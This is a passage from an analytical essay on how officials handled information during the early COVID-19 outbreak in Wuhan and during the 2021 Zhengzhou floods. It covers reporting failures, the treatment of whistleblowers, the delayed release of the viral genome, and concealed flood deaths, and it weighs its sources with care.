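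This is the best evidence for an innocent explanation, and it covers most of December. But by the 29th, one hospital had seven patients, its doctors had recognised that something was wrong, and officials at three levels knew about the cases. Yang Gonghuan, a retired official who helped set up the direct reporting system, said in a New York Times article (text preserved by News Sniffer) that under the rules the cases "of course should have been reported".

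The hospitals reported by telephone instead, according to Lv and colleagues. A telephone call informs only the person who answers it, but using one does not by itself suggest concealment. The Shanghai hospital that treated the first H7N9 patients also telephoned its local centre, at 2:30 a.m., and nobody accuses it of hiding anything. Reporting by telephone was probably lawful too, since the two-hour rule for online entries was not legally binding.

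At 3:10 p.m. on 30 December, Wuhan's health commission ordered hospitals to search for cases from the past week and email them to the commission by 4 p.m. This was a sensible way to count patients quickly, but it let the commission decide what to pass on.

Lv and colleagues conclude that from about this time local health officials told hospitals not to enter cases directly. In early January a hospital could enter a confirmed case only after the city and then the province had approved it. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital said that an instruction to report cautiously had turned into "trying not to report at all". According to Oxford University Press, staff at another hospital, Zhongnan, entered two patients anyway on 9 January. The system confirmed the submission, but the cases then disappeared from it, which ignorance of the category cannot explain.

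The evidence is weakest for 27 to 29 December, the days that matter most. The known instructions date from the 30th or later, so habit or the internal sign-off may have been enough to keep the first cases out of the system. The Regulatory Review emphasises that hospital heads had to approve any report and answered to the city's health commission, which answered to the city government. The article considers it "highly likely" that the Hubei government wanted Wuhan to avoid triggering the system. That is plausible, but the article infers it from who had power over whom and cites no order.

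Officials have done little to clear this up. Feng Zijian, a deputy head of China CDC, conceded only that the system was "not activated that expeditiously", according to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020). Liu points out that the government's June 2020 white paper on its response does not mention the monitoring of unexplained pneumonia.

### How the news reached Beijing

The health commission warned hospitals on 30 December not to release information without permission. Someone posted its first notice online twelve minutes after it was sent.

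| Time on 30 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:10 | The health commission sends hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 15:22 | Somebody posts the notice online |
| 17:43 | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, tells former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from the market have SARS |
| 18:42 | Li writes that the infection is a coronavirus whose type is not yet known |
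| 18:50 | The health commission sends a second notice, on treating patients |
| About 19:00 | Somebody posts the second notice online |
| Late evening | Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, learns of the outbreak from social media |

Gao had been looking through group chats. He telephoned the head of Wuhan's disease-control centre and learned that the number of cases was well above the threshold for reporting. He then alerted the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, which ordered experts to leave for Wuhan in the morning. "Everyone saw it on the internet," Gao later told a reporter, but his agency ran a national database designed so that it would not have to learn of outbreaks by chance.

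If the hospitals had entered their cases on 27 December, Beijing could have learned of the outbreak about three days earlier than it did. Three days matter in an epidemic, but officials took another three weeks to tell the public that the virus was spreading between people. The missing entries therefore account for only a small part of the delay.

The local investigators' findings may have mattered more. On 30 December a joint team from the Hubei and Wuhan disease-control centres reported no clusters of cases, although it also recorded a family with several infected members. China CDC's experts had not seen this report. In an article for Good Authority, Yang argues that if they had read it, or talked to infectious-disease doctors at the main hospitals, they would probably have recognised earlier that the virus passed from person to person. Gao learned from his telephone call how many patients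 there were, but apparently did not learn about the family.

### Ai Fen and Li Wenliang

On 30 December Ai Fen received a laboratory report that listed "SARS coronavirus" for a patient at her hospital. She circled the words in red, told her superiors, and sent a photograph of the report to a former classmate who had asked about it. The photograph spread among Wuhan's doctors that evening, and Li was one of those who passed it on.

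Late on 1 January the hospital's internal disciplinary office told Ai to come in the next morning. She later described the meeting in an interview with the state-owned magazine People. Censors soon removed the interview, but ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower* translates part of it. She said a hospital leader accused her of starting rumours and told her to instruct the more than 200 staff in her department, one by one, to say nothing about the disease, even to their husbands. She had to do this in person or by telephone, not in a group message. Ai offered to step down, but the leader refused. The police never questioned her.

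This account rests on Ai's word. If it is accurate, scientific caution does not easily explain the order. A manager who doubted the laboratory result could have asked doctors not to say "SARS" in public and still told them to wear masks until better tests came back. Silence within the hospital kept the warning from the people most likely to catch the disease. By 9 March, four of the hospital's staff had died and more than 200 had reportedly fallen ill. Ai regretted not having told "every damn person", and believed that some of those who died would have lived if everyone had been on guard from 1 January.

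Managers at Li's hospital were milder with him. They questioned him on the morning of 31 December and had him write a statement, but did not punish him. The police summoned him on 3 January. At the station he agreed that posting about SARS had been wrong, signed a formal reprimand for spreading false information, and left after about an hour.

On 1 January, the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight "rumourmongers". Li is usually counted among them, although he was reprimanded two days after the announcement. State television broadcast the punishments nationwide on 2 January, so any doctor in China could guess that a message to colleagues might lead to punishment.

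Li caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 34, and the public was furious. The same day the National Supervisory Commission, the state's top anti-corruption agency, opened an investigation. Its team interviewed officials in Wuhan's party committee, government, police, and health, propaganda and internet offices, collected more than 240 documents, and published its findings on 19 March:

- Li had not intended to disrupt public order, and had wanted to warn his classmates.
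- He had forwarded information without checking it, and some of it was not fully accurate.
- The reprimand was improper and the police had not followed correct procedure. The officer who questioned Li had signed for himself and for a colleague who was not there.
- The police should revoke the reprimand and hold those responsible to account.

The criticism of Li is correct but incomplete. He said the patients had SARS, which they did not, and 59 minutes later he wrote that the type of coronavirus was still unknown. As an eye doctor, he could not have verified a laboratory result that the authorities were withholding. In an interview published with the findings, the head of the investigation acknowledged that Li's messages had helped draw attention to the epidemic. He also attacked "hostile forces" for presenting Li, a Communist Party member, as an opponent of the system.

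Wuhan's police revoked the reprimand and apologised to Li's family, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*. They gave a deputy chief a demerit and the officer an admonition, Taiwan News reported. China Media Project (2020) objected that the commission had called the police action improper without going further into the question. There are grounds for this objection because, according to the findings, the police were acting under the city's arrangements for controlling the epidemic and had relied on a notice from the city's health commission. Somebody above the police station had evidently decided that online talk of SARS was a police matter, but the investigators did not name that person or mention Ai Fen in the published findings, and the two people punished were police officers. The investigators did promise that other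 bodies would look further into slow and negligent responses.

### What the city told the public

The notice the police relied on was Wuhan's first public statement about the outbreak, which the city's health commission issued at 13:38 on 31 December. The commission reported 27 cases of viral pneumonia and said investigators had found no obvious spread between people and no infected medical staff. It did not mention a coronavirus. Li's second message, sent to a private chat group the evening before, was therefore more informative about the cause.

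The notice's claim about medical staff may have been true that day, since the reports of infected doctors and nurses come from January. Its claim that investigators had found no obvious spread between people was a generous reading of uncertain evidence. Members of a family can fall ill because one infects another or because all were exposed to the same source, and on 31 December nobody could be sure which had happened. But the parents and son in Zhang Jixian's ward had no known connection to the market, which should have made a shared source there seem less likely. It would have been more honest for the notice to say that investigators did not yet know whether the disease was spreading between people.

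Officials knew about the coronavirus. Vision Medicals had told the health commission, and Cao Bin, a doctor on the team of experts from Beijing, said they heard about the laboratory results soon after arriving on 31 December. Yang describes a meeting in Wuhan that day at which the decision to close the market drew on genetic evidence. The commission had a respectable reason to hold back, because a commercial laboratory can be wrong and the word "SARS" would have frightened millions of people. The laboratory report that Ai circled did name the wrong virus. Still, the commission deliberately withheld a relevant result when it could have described the finding as preliminary, which would have told doctors elsewhere what to look for.

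According to Oxford University Press, Wuhan issued the notice with national approval. On 1 January an official of the National Health Commission told the Wuhan Institute of Virology to release no results about the outbreak. From 31 December onwards, national officials knew about the coronavirus and did not tell the public either, so the failure was no longer simply a local government hiding the truth from Beijing.

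### Politics and the market theory, or a hard diagnosis?

Yang argues that China had the data but did not use them properly. Political pressure for stability discouraged open warnings. Officials and experts were too sure that the disease came from animals at the market, and they gave too little weight to the possibility that people were infecting each other.

China had prepared for this kind of outbreak, so lack of preparation was not the problem. In July 2019 the National Health Commission held a national exercise that simulated a new coronavirus arriving from abroad. Hubei rehearsed for an imported case of MERS, another dangerous coronavirus, before it hosted the Military World Games. Gao said that spring that he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. Such confidence may itself have done harm, because people who trust a reporting system have less reason to check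 for outbreaks it has missed.

It was reasonable at first to believe that the market was the source. H7N9 had come from poultry, and four of the first seven patients at Zhang's hospital came from the market. But on 30 December the joint investigation team wrote this belief into its definition of a case, which required a pneumonia patient to have been exposed to the market or be related to someone who had been. A person who caught the virus from a stranger on a bus would not count, however typical the symptoms. Every patient on the list would therefore have a link to the market, which would seem to confirm that the market was the source. Even investigators acting in good faith could miss an epidemic this way.

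The main argument in the authorities' defence is that a new disease is hard to recognise. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* makes this case well. Chinese surveillance depended on confirmed diagnoses, hospitals could not routinely test for an unknown virus, and the symptoms looked like those of ordinary illnesses until enough patients had shown the same unusual pattern.

*Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares the speed of Wuhan's response with that of Shanghai's response to H7N9. In Shanghai the hospital reported to its local centre on day 6, and in Wuhan this took until day 20. The comparison is unfair to Wuhan's doctors because Shanghai's day 1 was the first patient's admission to hospital, while Wuhan's was 8 December, when the first recorded patient fell ill. The paper assumes that this patient entered hospital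 the same day. H7N9 was also easier to take seriously, because the first death came seven days after the first identified case, compared with 32 days in Wuhan.

The comparison is fairer if it starts when a doctor noticed that members of one family were ill. The hospital in Shanghai then called the local centre within hours and the one in Wuhan took about a day, so Wuhan's doctors were not much slower. By the researchers' count, laboratories took 12 days to identify and check the virus in Wuhan and 31 in Shanghai. The difficulty of recognising a new disease explains most of the delay before 26 December but very little of the delay after it.

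In June 2020, Swaine found no clear proof that officials had deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious. He put more weight on rigid approvals, overly strict diagnostic criteria and officials' habitual resistance to unauthorised talk. For the period up to 3 January, his conclusion still seems right as worded, because there is no proof that anyone knew by then how contagious the virus was. But the evidence does support the lesser charge that officials knew patients had a virus resembling SARS, kept this from the public, and punished people who mentioned it.

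The two factors in Yang's explanation also made each other worse. If the disease came only from a market, closing the market would end it, and a few weeks of silence would seem to do little harm. The silence discouraged the doctors who were seeing patients who did not fit the market theory. On 3 January, the day Li signed his reprimand, staff at Zhongnan Hospital identified a SARS-like coronavirus in a family of three, none of whom had been to the market.

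## January 2020: what Wuhan and Beijing held back

Experts from Beijing reached Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and soon heard of the laboratory results pointing to a coronavirus. The National Health Commission confirmed on 8 January that a new coronavirus had caused the outbreak, according to Swaine. Officials told the public on 20 January that it was spreading from person to person, and Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January. During those three weeks, officials in Wuhan and Hubei kept giving Beijing incomplete information, and Beijing withheld much from the public and other countries.

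### Orders to the laboratories

Around the new year, an official at Hubei's health commission ordered a genomics company to stop testing Wuhan samples of the new disease and to destroy the ones it had. A company employee described the order anonymously in Caixin Global's *How early signs of a SARS-like virus were spotted, spread and throttled* (2020). Swaine dates the first such instructions to 30 December.

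On 3 January the National Health Commission extended the policy to the whole country. Laboratories needed permission to publish anything about the disease, and had to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them. Caixin Global noted that the commission had not named these institutions. The American campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which published the full order, adds in *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* that the institutions had to be at provincial level or above. A laboratory trying to comply may have found it easier to destroy its samples than to find out where to send them.

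Liu Dengfeng, a commission official, confirmed the order in May 2020 and said it had helped to prevent biosafety risks, according to Al Arabiya's *China admits that labs destroyed coronavirus samples on safety concerns* (2020). Officials also said they wanted four state laboratories to identify the virus at the same time so that the results would be consistent. These are reasonable grounds for controlling samples, since an unknown relative of the SARS virus is dangerous in a poorly equipped laboratory. But they do not explain the ban on publishing, because a genetic sequence cannot infect anyone.

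### The delayed genome

Laboratories anywhere can use a virus's genome, its full genetic code, to design a test or to check whether a patient has the same virus. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the new virus's genome by 2 January. China CDC sequenced it on 3 January, according to a presentation by Wang (2020), a researcher at its virus institute. By 5 January, a third government laboratory and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai also had the genome, and Zhang warned the National Health Commission that the virus was "likely infectious".

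None of them published until 11 January, when Zhang put the sequence on a website for virologists without waiting for the authorities. The government laboratories released theirs the next day, which suggests they had been ready for some time. In an investigation published by the Los Angeles Times as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), the Associated Press (AP) blamed the delay on tight controls on information and competition between Chinese health institutions.

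A nine-day delay is short by the standards of academic publishing, and China CDC could still develop a test because it already had the sequence. The delay did more harm to other countries. Scientists in Bangkok found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

The World Health Organization (WHO) publicly praised China for sharing the genome "immediately", but its staff were frustrated, according to recordings of internal meetings that the AP obtained. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained that officials were passing on information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. After the genome came out, China took at least two weeks to give WHO detailed data on patients. The AP concluded that China had done the minimum that international law required, and that WHO had probably flattered it to get more information.

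### Two weeks without a new case

Local investigators were already requiring that patients have a link to the Huanan market on 30 December, and on 3 January Wuhan's health commission added that requirement to its guide for diagnosing patients, according to The New York Times' *China Created a Fail-Safe System to Track Contagions. It Failed* (2020). Swaine reports that officials passed on the criteria only by telephone, voice message or in person, so they left little in writing. Besides the local approvals, the patient needed a positive test, and a laboratory in Beijing had to sequence the sample.

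Hardly anyone could meet all of these conditions. China CDC's internal bulletins show no newly registered cases from 5 January until 17 January, when Hubei held its two main political meetings of the year. WHO passed this result on to the world in a notice that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) released. The notice listed 41 confirmed cases, none detected since 3 January, and cited the Chinese government as saying there was no clear evidence that the virus passed easily between people.

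The market rule alone would have hidden much of the outbreak. Wuhan's disease-control centre later identified 174 people who had fallen ill in 2019. Of those whose history investigators knew, 44.6 per cent had not been to any market, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

The shortage of tests is a better excuse. Until about 11 January, laboratories had no kit designed for the new virus and used SARS kits instead. Auditors found on 10 January that these regularly missed infected patients, according to CNN's *The Wuhan files*, which draws on 117 leaked pages from Hubei's disease-control centre. But officials could have published a count of suspected cases, which required no test, alongside the confirmed ones.

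In *Wuhan's experience in curbing the spread of coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2020) later worked out how many people had been ill. They sorted 6,872 patients from clinics and hospitals in Wuchang, one of Wuhan's central districts, by the week their symptoms began.

| Symptoms began | Patients | Average days until diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 21–27 December | 5 | 50.0 |
| 28 December–3 January | 34 | 36.7 |
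| 4–10 January | 68 | 25.3 |
| 11–17 January | 405 | 19.7 |
| 18–24 January | 1,796 | 14.3 |
| 25–31 January | 2,231 | 10.6 |
| 15–21 February | 137 | 2.5 |

The first four rows add up to 512 people who had fallen ill by 17 January, in a district with about 15 per cent of the city's cases. The official total for all of Wuhan was 41 for most of the preceding week. Nobody could have found all 512 at the time, but none of them was diagnosed before 18 January.

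The best-known number in the CNN documents comes from an internal report from early March, which put the average wait between first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis at 23.3 days. The Wuchang average for the whole period was 11.1 days. The 23.3-day figure is about right for people who fell ill in the first half of January, when the delay mattered most, but it seems too long for the epidemic as a whole.

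The leaked papers also contain higher case counts than the public figures. On 10 February Hubei's officials counted 5,918 new cases internally, while the public figure for all of China was 2,478. The public figure was lower mostly because it left out patients whom doctors had diagnosed from scans or only suspected of having the disease. CNN found many inconsistencies in the documents but no evidence of a deliberate attempt to hide findings.

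It remains uncertain who was responsible for the two weeks without recorded cases. The AP could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them. One incident is evidence against Beijing. On 12 January, a team under the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed the virus in six members of a family in Shenzhen, a thousand kilometres from Wuhan and its local politics. Yuen said he told disease-control centres at every level, including the national one. The national bulletins do not include the six, and Shenzhen did not record its first case until a week later.

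### What the experts from Beijing were told

The National Health Commission sent its own experts to Wuhan, so it did not have to rely on written reports. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who arrived on 9 January, said local officials "sounded very relaxed" and told him that the illness was much like seasonal flu and that none of several hundred close contacts had fallen ill. Lam (2020) cites another visiting expert, whose team went to the fever clinics of seven large hospitals and heard of no infected staff. The team suspected that the virus was passing between people but found no evidence, and blamed this on unreliable testimony from health officials and hospital managers.

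More than half a dozen doctors and nurses had in fact fallen ill by then. If the experts' accounts are accurate, somebody lied to them or had deliberately avoided finding out. But the experts had their own reasons to blame Wuhan. They had looked mainly for severe pneumonia in people with a link to the market, which made it hard to detect infection between people. And Xu Jianguo, who led the first team, went far beyond the evidence, though no local official forced him to, when he told a Hong Kong newspaper on 6 January that there was "absolutely no chance that this will spread widely" during the new year travel season.

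A third team went to Wuhan on 18 January and concluded within about a day that the virus was spreading between people. Its members included Yuen and Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory doctor famous for his work on SARS. The team had far more patients to see than the earlier teams, but Zhong had also heard from former students who worked in the city. Swaine thinks Beijing may have sent this team because it had begun to distrust what local officials were telling it.

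### Six days in January

By 14 January Beijing was worried enough to prepare the whole health system. That day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial officials to pass on instructions from President Xi Jinping, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice-Premier Sun Chunlan. An anonymous medical source gave the AP a memo of the meeting, and two other people confirmed its contents. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the AP's investigation as *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020).

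According to the memo, Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. Clusters of cases suggested that people might be infecting each other, and the situation had "changed significantly" because of a case confirmed in Thailand the day before. The memo continues: "All localities must prepare for and respond to a pandemic."

Officials then acted quickly, but in private:

- The commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and protecting staff, and marked them not for public disclosure.
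- China CDC went to its highest level of emergency on 15 January and set up 14 working groups.
- Hubei received orders to check temperatures at transport hubs and cut back large gatherings.
- A committee of party, government and military bodies launched a national hygiene campaign against seasonal infections without linking it to the new virus, according to *China’s Mid-January 2020 ‘Patriotic Health Campaign’*.

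Li Qun, the head of China CDC's emergency centre, said on state television on 15 January that "the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission is low". He was appointed that same day to lead the group drawing up emergency plans. On 18 January a Wuhan neighbourhood held a new year banquet for tens of thousands of people. Xi first spoke publicly about the virus on 20 January, and Zhong announced on television that it was spreading between people. The AP estimates that more than 3,000 people had caught it during those six days.

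In its summary, the AP wrote that leaders had "secretly determined" that a pandemic was likely. This goes somewhat beyond the memo, which still described infection between people as only "possible". Several experts defended the delay. Ray Yip, who used to run the US CDC's office in China, said officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that a false alarm would have left officials with less credibility when they next needed it.

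This defence is weaker because Li Qun reassured the public, rather than staying quiet, just as his colleagues were preparing for the outbreak to worsen. Even an uncertain warning would have been useful, because people who heard that the disease might be contagious could at least have stayed away from banquets. The memo does not explain why officials did not warn the public. Ma stressed social stability ahead of the national political meetings in March, so politics is a likely but unproven motive.

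### Who was allowed to speak

In late January, Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, defended himself on state television by saying, "As a local government official, I could disclose information only after being authorized." This was at odds with the emergency law, under which local governments decided whether to warn the public about most health emergencies. His statement is more convincing as a description of practice, since Wuhan had sought national approval even for its first notice, and the National Health Commission had banned laboratories from publishing. China CDC had no authority to warn the public either. But the need for permission cannot explain why Wuhan's officials restricted the case criteria or told visiting experts that the disease was mild.

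The central government blamed local officials. It dismissed two leaders of Hubei's health commission in February, and then the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan. Swaine notes that it punished only local officials, as it had after SARS, apparently to deflect blame from the top. On the evidence, Wuhan and Hubei deserve most of the blame for the poor information Beijing received in the first half of January. But Beijing itself imposed the publication ban and chose to stay silent after 14 January.

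China's official account leaves out this division of blame. In a June 2020 white paper, the State Council said that China had published information in a "timely, open and transparent fashion" and released it "as early as possible". Some of this is true. Wuhan announced the outbreak on 31 December, officials briefed WHO on 3 January, and scientists shared the genome within the next two weeks. But the genome was not released "as early as possible", because three government laboratories held it back for a week.

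The foreign ministry's claim that China reported the outbreak to WHO immediately is also doubtful. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), WHO first heard of it on 31 December from Wuhan's public notice and from press reports that Taiwan's disease-control agency and a monitoring website had picked up. WHO then had to ask China for details. But The New York Times reports that the government informed WHO's Beijing office on 31 December.

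### What an earlier response might have saved

One modelling study, whose authors included an expert from Wuhan's disease-control centre, estimated that introducing social distancing, masks and travel restrictions a week earlier would have reduced infections by up to two-thirds. The estimate is for these measures combined, not for an earlier warning alone.

The estimate depends mainly on how fast the outbreak was growing. If infections multiply by *g* each week, and the final total is proportional to the number of people infected when controls begin, then starting *w* weeks earlier leaves 1/*g*^*w* of the cases. A two-thirds cut from starting one week earlier therefore implies *g* = 3. At that rate, starting three weeks earlier would leave 1/27 of the cases, a cut of 96 per cent, and another study estimated 95 per cent. This growth rate is realistic, because China CDC's retrospective data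 show the outbreak growing 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January, or 3.2- to 3.8-fold a week.

By the same calculation, acting six days earlier would have prevented about 60 per cent of infections. That overstates the harm done by the silence after 14 January, since it assumes that a warning would have worked as well as closing a city. Li and colleagues estimate that daily infections in Wuchang fell between 18 and 22 January, before the lockdown. Zhong's announcement may partly explain the fall, although the fall began two days before he spoke. Infections rose again when the sudden lockdown sent crowds into the shops and families gathered for the new year.

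The estimate also assumes that locking down a week earlier was politically possible. The official count at that point was 41 cases, and hardly any government would close a city the size of Wuhan over so few. Leaders would have needed an honest count before they could act that early.

### What outside investigators could not get

Three international reviews have examined the outbreak, and none could compel anyone in China to answer questions or hand over documents. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO convened, reported in 2021. It worked from published studies, government submissions, interviews and WHO's internal papers, and had no comparable access to Chinese ministries' internal papers. It said it did not intend to assign blame, but its interim report found that "local and national health authorities in China" could have acted more forcefully in January,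 as quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. The panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) added that information about cases had not been available quickly enough.

The second review was a joint study by Chinese and international scientists in January and February 2021. In the work plan published by WHO (2021), the international members asked for raw interviews with the earliest patients, a line-by-line list of possible earlier cases, and sickness records for hospital and laboratory staff. The Chinese side had already searched some 76,000 medical records for early cases, but its definition of a case was so strict that it would have missed milder ones. Both sides agreed that the search should be repeated.

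WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens carried out the third review. It reported in June 2025 that it had received no original raw data from any source. According to WHO (2025), China had not shared:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients;
- details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets;
- information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories.

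The group therefore could not rule out a laboratory accident, though it thought most of the available evidence supported an animal origin. It had also asked the German and American governments for information but had not received everything it needed. Chinese scientists did carry out one of the recommended studies, and found no antibodies to the virus in 43,850 stored samples from Wuhan blood donors.

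China's National Health Commission rejected the criticism in *China National Health Commission does not Approve Part of the SAGO’s* (2025), calling the group's demands groundless and saying that China had shared its data "without reservation". The requests were still open in early 2026, when 23 of the group's original members restated their position, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*.

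All of the missing data would help establish where the virus came from, but very little of it would reveal which officials knew what in January 2020. A domestic investigation would have been much more useful for that. The State Council published a long report six months after the Tianjin explosions. It has published no such investigation of the early response to COVID-19, only white papers defending that response. The inquiry into Li Wenliang's treatment covered one doctor and a police station. A full investigation would have required questioning the National Health Commission, which is part of the State Council, and asking what instructions Xi, Li Keqiang and Sun had given before the teleconference of 14 January.

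## Zhengzhou, 2021: unheeded warnings and uncounted deaths

The State Council investigated the floods that struck Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province and a city of about ten million people, in July 2021. This was China's first national inquiry of its kind into a natural disaster. On 20 July the city's main weather station measured 624.1 mm of rain, almost as much as Zhengzhou gets in an average year. The storm left 398 people dead or missing in Henan, 380 of them in Zhengzhou and the smaller towns and villages it governs.

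Zhengzhou's officials received warnings as the storm built up but did not act on them. In the weeks afterwards, they hid known deaths from their superiors. The investigators explained both findings in an interview with Xinhua, which Zhengzhou Daily published as *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022).

### Five red warnings

Forecasters and flood officials used separate scales. The weather bureau graded its rainstorm warnings by colour, with red the most severe. A red warning should have led the city to stop gatherings, classes and business. The flood-control headquarters set the city's emergency response, from level IV up to level I. The investigators found no effective mechanism linking the two, so the response could stay below level I even after the bureau had issued repeated red warnings.

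| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17–18 July | Heavy rain falls mainly on northern Henan, and Zhengzhou's leaders take no decisive action |
| 19 July, 16:00 | The city holds an urgent meeting on flood control |
| 20 July, 08:30 | The city holds another urgent meeting |
| 11:00 | The headquarters raises the response from level IV to level II |
| 13:00–15:00 | Most of the victims in the western hills die or disappear |
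| 16:00–17:00 | 201.9 mm of rain falls in one hour |
| 16:01 | The weather bureau issues its fifth red warning |
| 16:30 | The headquarters raises the response to level I |
| About 18:00 | Floodwater traps a train on metro line 5 |

The next morning's Zhengzhou Daily, the newspaper of the city's party committee, ran a banner about swift response and reported that the city had raised its response by three levels in five and a half hours. The investigators judged that level I had come too late, and the timing of the deaths supports them. In the four county-level cities in the hills, 251 people died or went missing, more than 90 per cent of them between 13:00 and 15:00. At least 226 people, well over half of Zhengzhou's victims, were therefore dead or missing before the record hour of rain began.

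If the headquarters had gone straight to level I at 11:00, people in the hills would have had about two hours to leave, though some would probably still have stayed. In Wangzongdian, a village where 23 people died or disappeared, the investigators also blamed a poor local emergency plan and a late evacuation. The city's own rules required level I when the Changzhuang reservoir got into serious difficulty, but the headquarters did not declare it in time.

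The city's leaders had the warnings but did not believe that a northern city would get that much rain, and thought the main dangers were the Yellow River and the reservoirs. They had some reason to doubt the forecasts, since northern China has only one or two regional rainstorms a year, according to Xinmin Weekly (2021). But this was a poor guide to the risk in Henan, where a typhoon in 1975 had dropped 218.1 mm of rain in an hour elsewhere in the province.

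A rainstorm warning gives the expected amount of rain. Before the city can act on it, somebody has to work out which tunnels will flood and which villages to evacuate, and somebody with authority has to accept the risk of a false alarm. The investigators found that Zhengzhou confused bad-weather forecasts with disaster warnings, and that different departments issued warnings separately. The city had four command headquarters with overlapping duties, one each for floods and drought, urban flooding, weather disasters, and landslides. The flood and drought headquarters alone had four offices.

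No city leader was in the command centre at the critical time. The leaders had gone out to trouble spots, where some ran into each other and others got stuck on the road, so none of them knew how the city as a whole was faring. Zhengzhou Daily's front page had reported these visits approvingly, as leaders directing the rescue on the spot. It also carried an instruction from Xi Jinping that officials should take command at the front. An official who stays at a desk during a flood can look idle, even when they are most useful there.

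### How good were the forecasts?

The city's leaders had one reasonable excuse, which was that the storm was hard to forecast. *A Review of Research on the Record-Breaking Precipitation Event in Henan Province* reports that all the global forecasting models in operational use failed to predict how hard the rain would fall and where it would be heaviest. DW also reported that the forecasts were wrong about the storm's timing, strength and location. After the floods, Zhengzhou's weather bureau said that forecasters can often give only the broad area where a local storm may hit, and that even in the United States, 24-hour rainstorm forecasts are only 22 to 23 per cent accurate. A mayor who closed a city of ten million people at every such forecast would often do so unnecessarily.

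This excuse is much stronger for 17 and 18 July than for the 20th. By eight that morning, the weather station on Mount Song, in the western hills, had measured 364.6 mm of rain in 24 hours. Officials could tell from the rain gauges, without a forecast, that the hills were in danger. The measures attached to a red warning also didn't depend on knowing exactly where the rain would be heaviest. Closing schools and offices for a day would have kept many people off the roads and the metro.

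### Metro line 5 and the Jingguang tunnel

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Subway Disaster That Killed 14 in Central China*, which Fudan University republished, tells the story of Zou Deqiang and Wang Yunlong, colleagues who were in Zhengzhou on business. At around four in the afternoon they were looking for a taxi. They filmed themselves dipping their feet in the ankle-deep water, then took the metro. Two hours later they were on a packed underground train that was filling with water, and Zou did not survive. Like most people in the city that day, they went about their business after four or five red warnings because offices were open and the trains were running.

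The water came from a rail yard more than three kilometres from the station nearest the train. The metro company had broken the rules by building the yard in a low-lying spot 30 metres from the approved site, and the wall meant to keep water out was badly made. The flood knocked the wall down and ran into the tunnel. According to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*, investigators found that the driver then made things worse by reversing the train further down the tunnel, and that the company's "chaotic" response badly delayed the rescue. More than 400 passengers were on the train, and 14 people died.

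The managers of the Jingguang North Road tunnel, an underground expressway, stopped traffic at 16:16, when water was already pouring in. By 17:30 most of the tunnel was under water. Six people drowned, including two middle-school students who had ridden in on an electric bicycle, and the flood submerged 247 cars. Traffic was jammed near the exit, and neither the police nor transport staff got people out of their cars fast enough.

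The managers closed the tunnel 14 minutes before the city declared level I, so they evidently did not need the headquarters' permission. An earlier declaration would have pushed them to act sooner, but they could have closed the tunnel at any time that afternoon. The official English summary from China's State Council says the deaths in the metro and the tunnel "were not supposed to take place". That seems fair because, although the rain far exceeded the capacity of the city's drains, keeping people out of a tunnel does not depend on drainage.

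### The death toll triples

| Date | Official toll for Henan |
|---|---|
| 21 July | 25 dead, 7 missing |
| 27 July | 63 dead |
| 30 July | 99 dead |
| 2 August | 302 dead, 50 missing |
| 30 September (published 21 January 2022) | 398 dead or missing |

The figure for 27 July comes from DG ECHO's *China* (2021), a bulletin from the European Commission's humanitarian office, and those for 30 July and 2 August come from an Associated Press story that the Nepali news site Setopati carried. The slow rise during July might reflect an honest count, as rescuers pumped out basements and dug through mud. The jump over the following weekend does not look like one, because rescuers can hardly have found 203 bodies in three days, nearly two weeks after the storm. On 2 August officials also attributed 189 deaths to floods and mudslides, and at least 39 people had died in underground areas, according to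 DW's *Death toll in China floods rises to 302* (2021). Officials must have been gathering these details for some time.

The State Council's disaster relief regulations require emergency departments in affected areas to report casualties to their superiors every day until the situation is stable, and to publish them promptly. Zhengzhou did not do this. More than a week after the floods, it had reported only 97 deaths to its superiors.

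The investigators found that officials had concealed 139 of the 380 deaths and disappearances in Zhengzhou "at different stages":

- the city's own authorities concealed 75;
- the counties and districts below them concealed 49;
- townships and urban subdistricts concealed 15.

City officials therefore withheld more than half of the concealed cases. If most of these 75 came up through the townships and counties, then officials there did their duty in reporting them. Some may instead have reached the city directly, for example through the police or the metro company.

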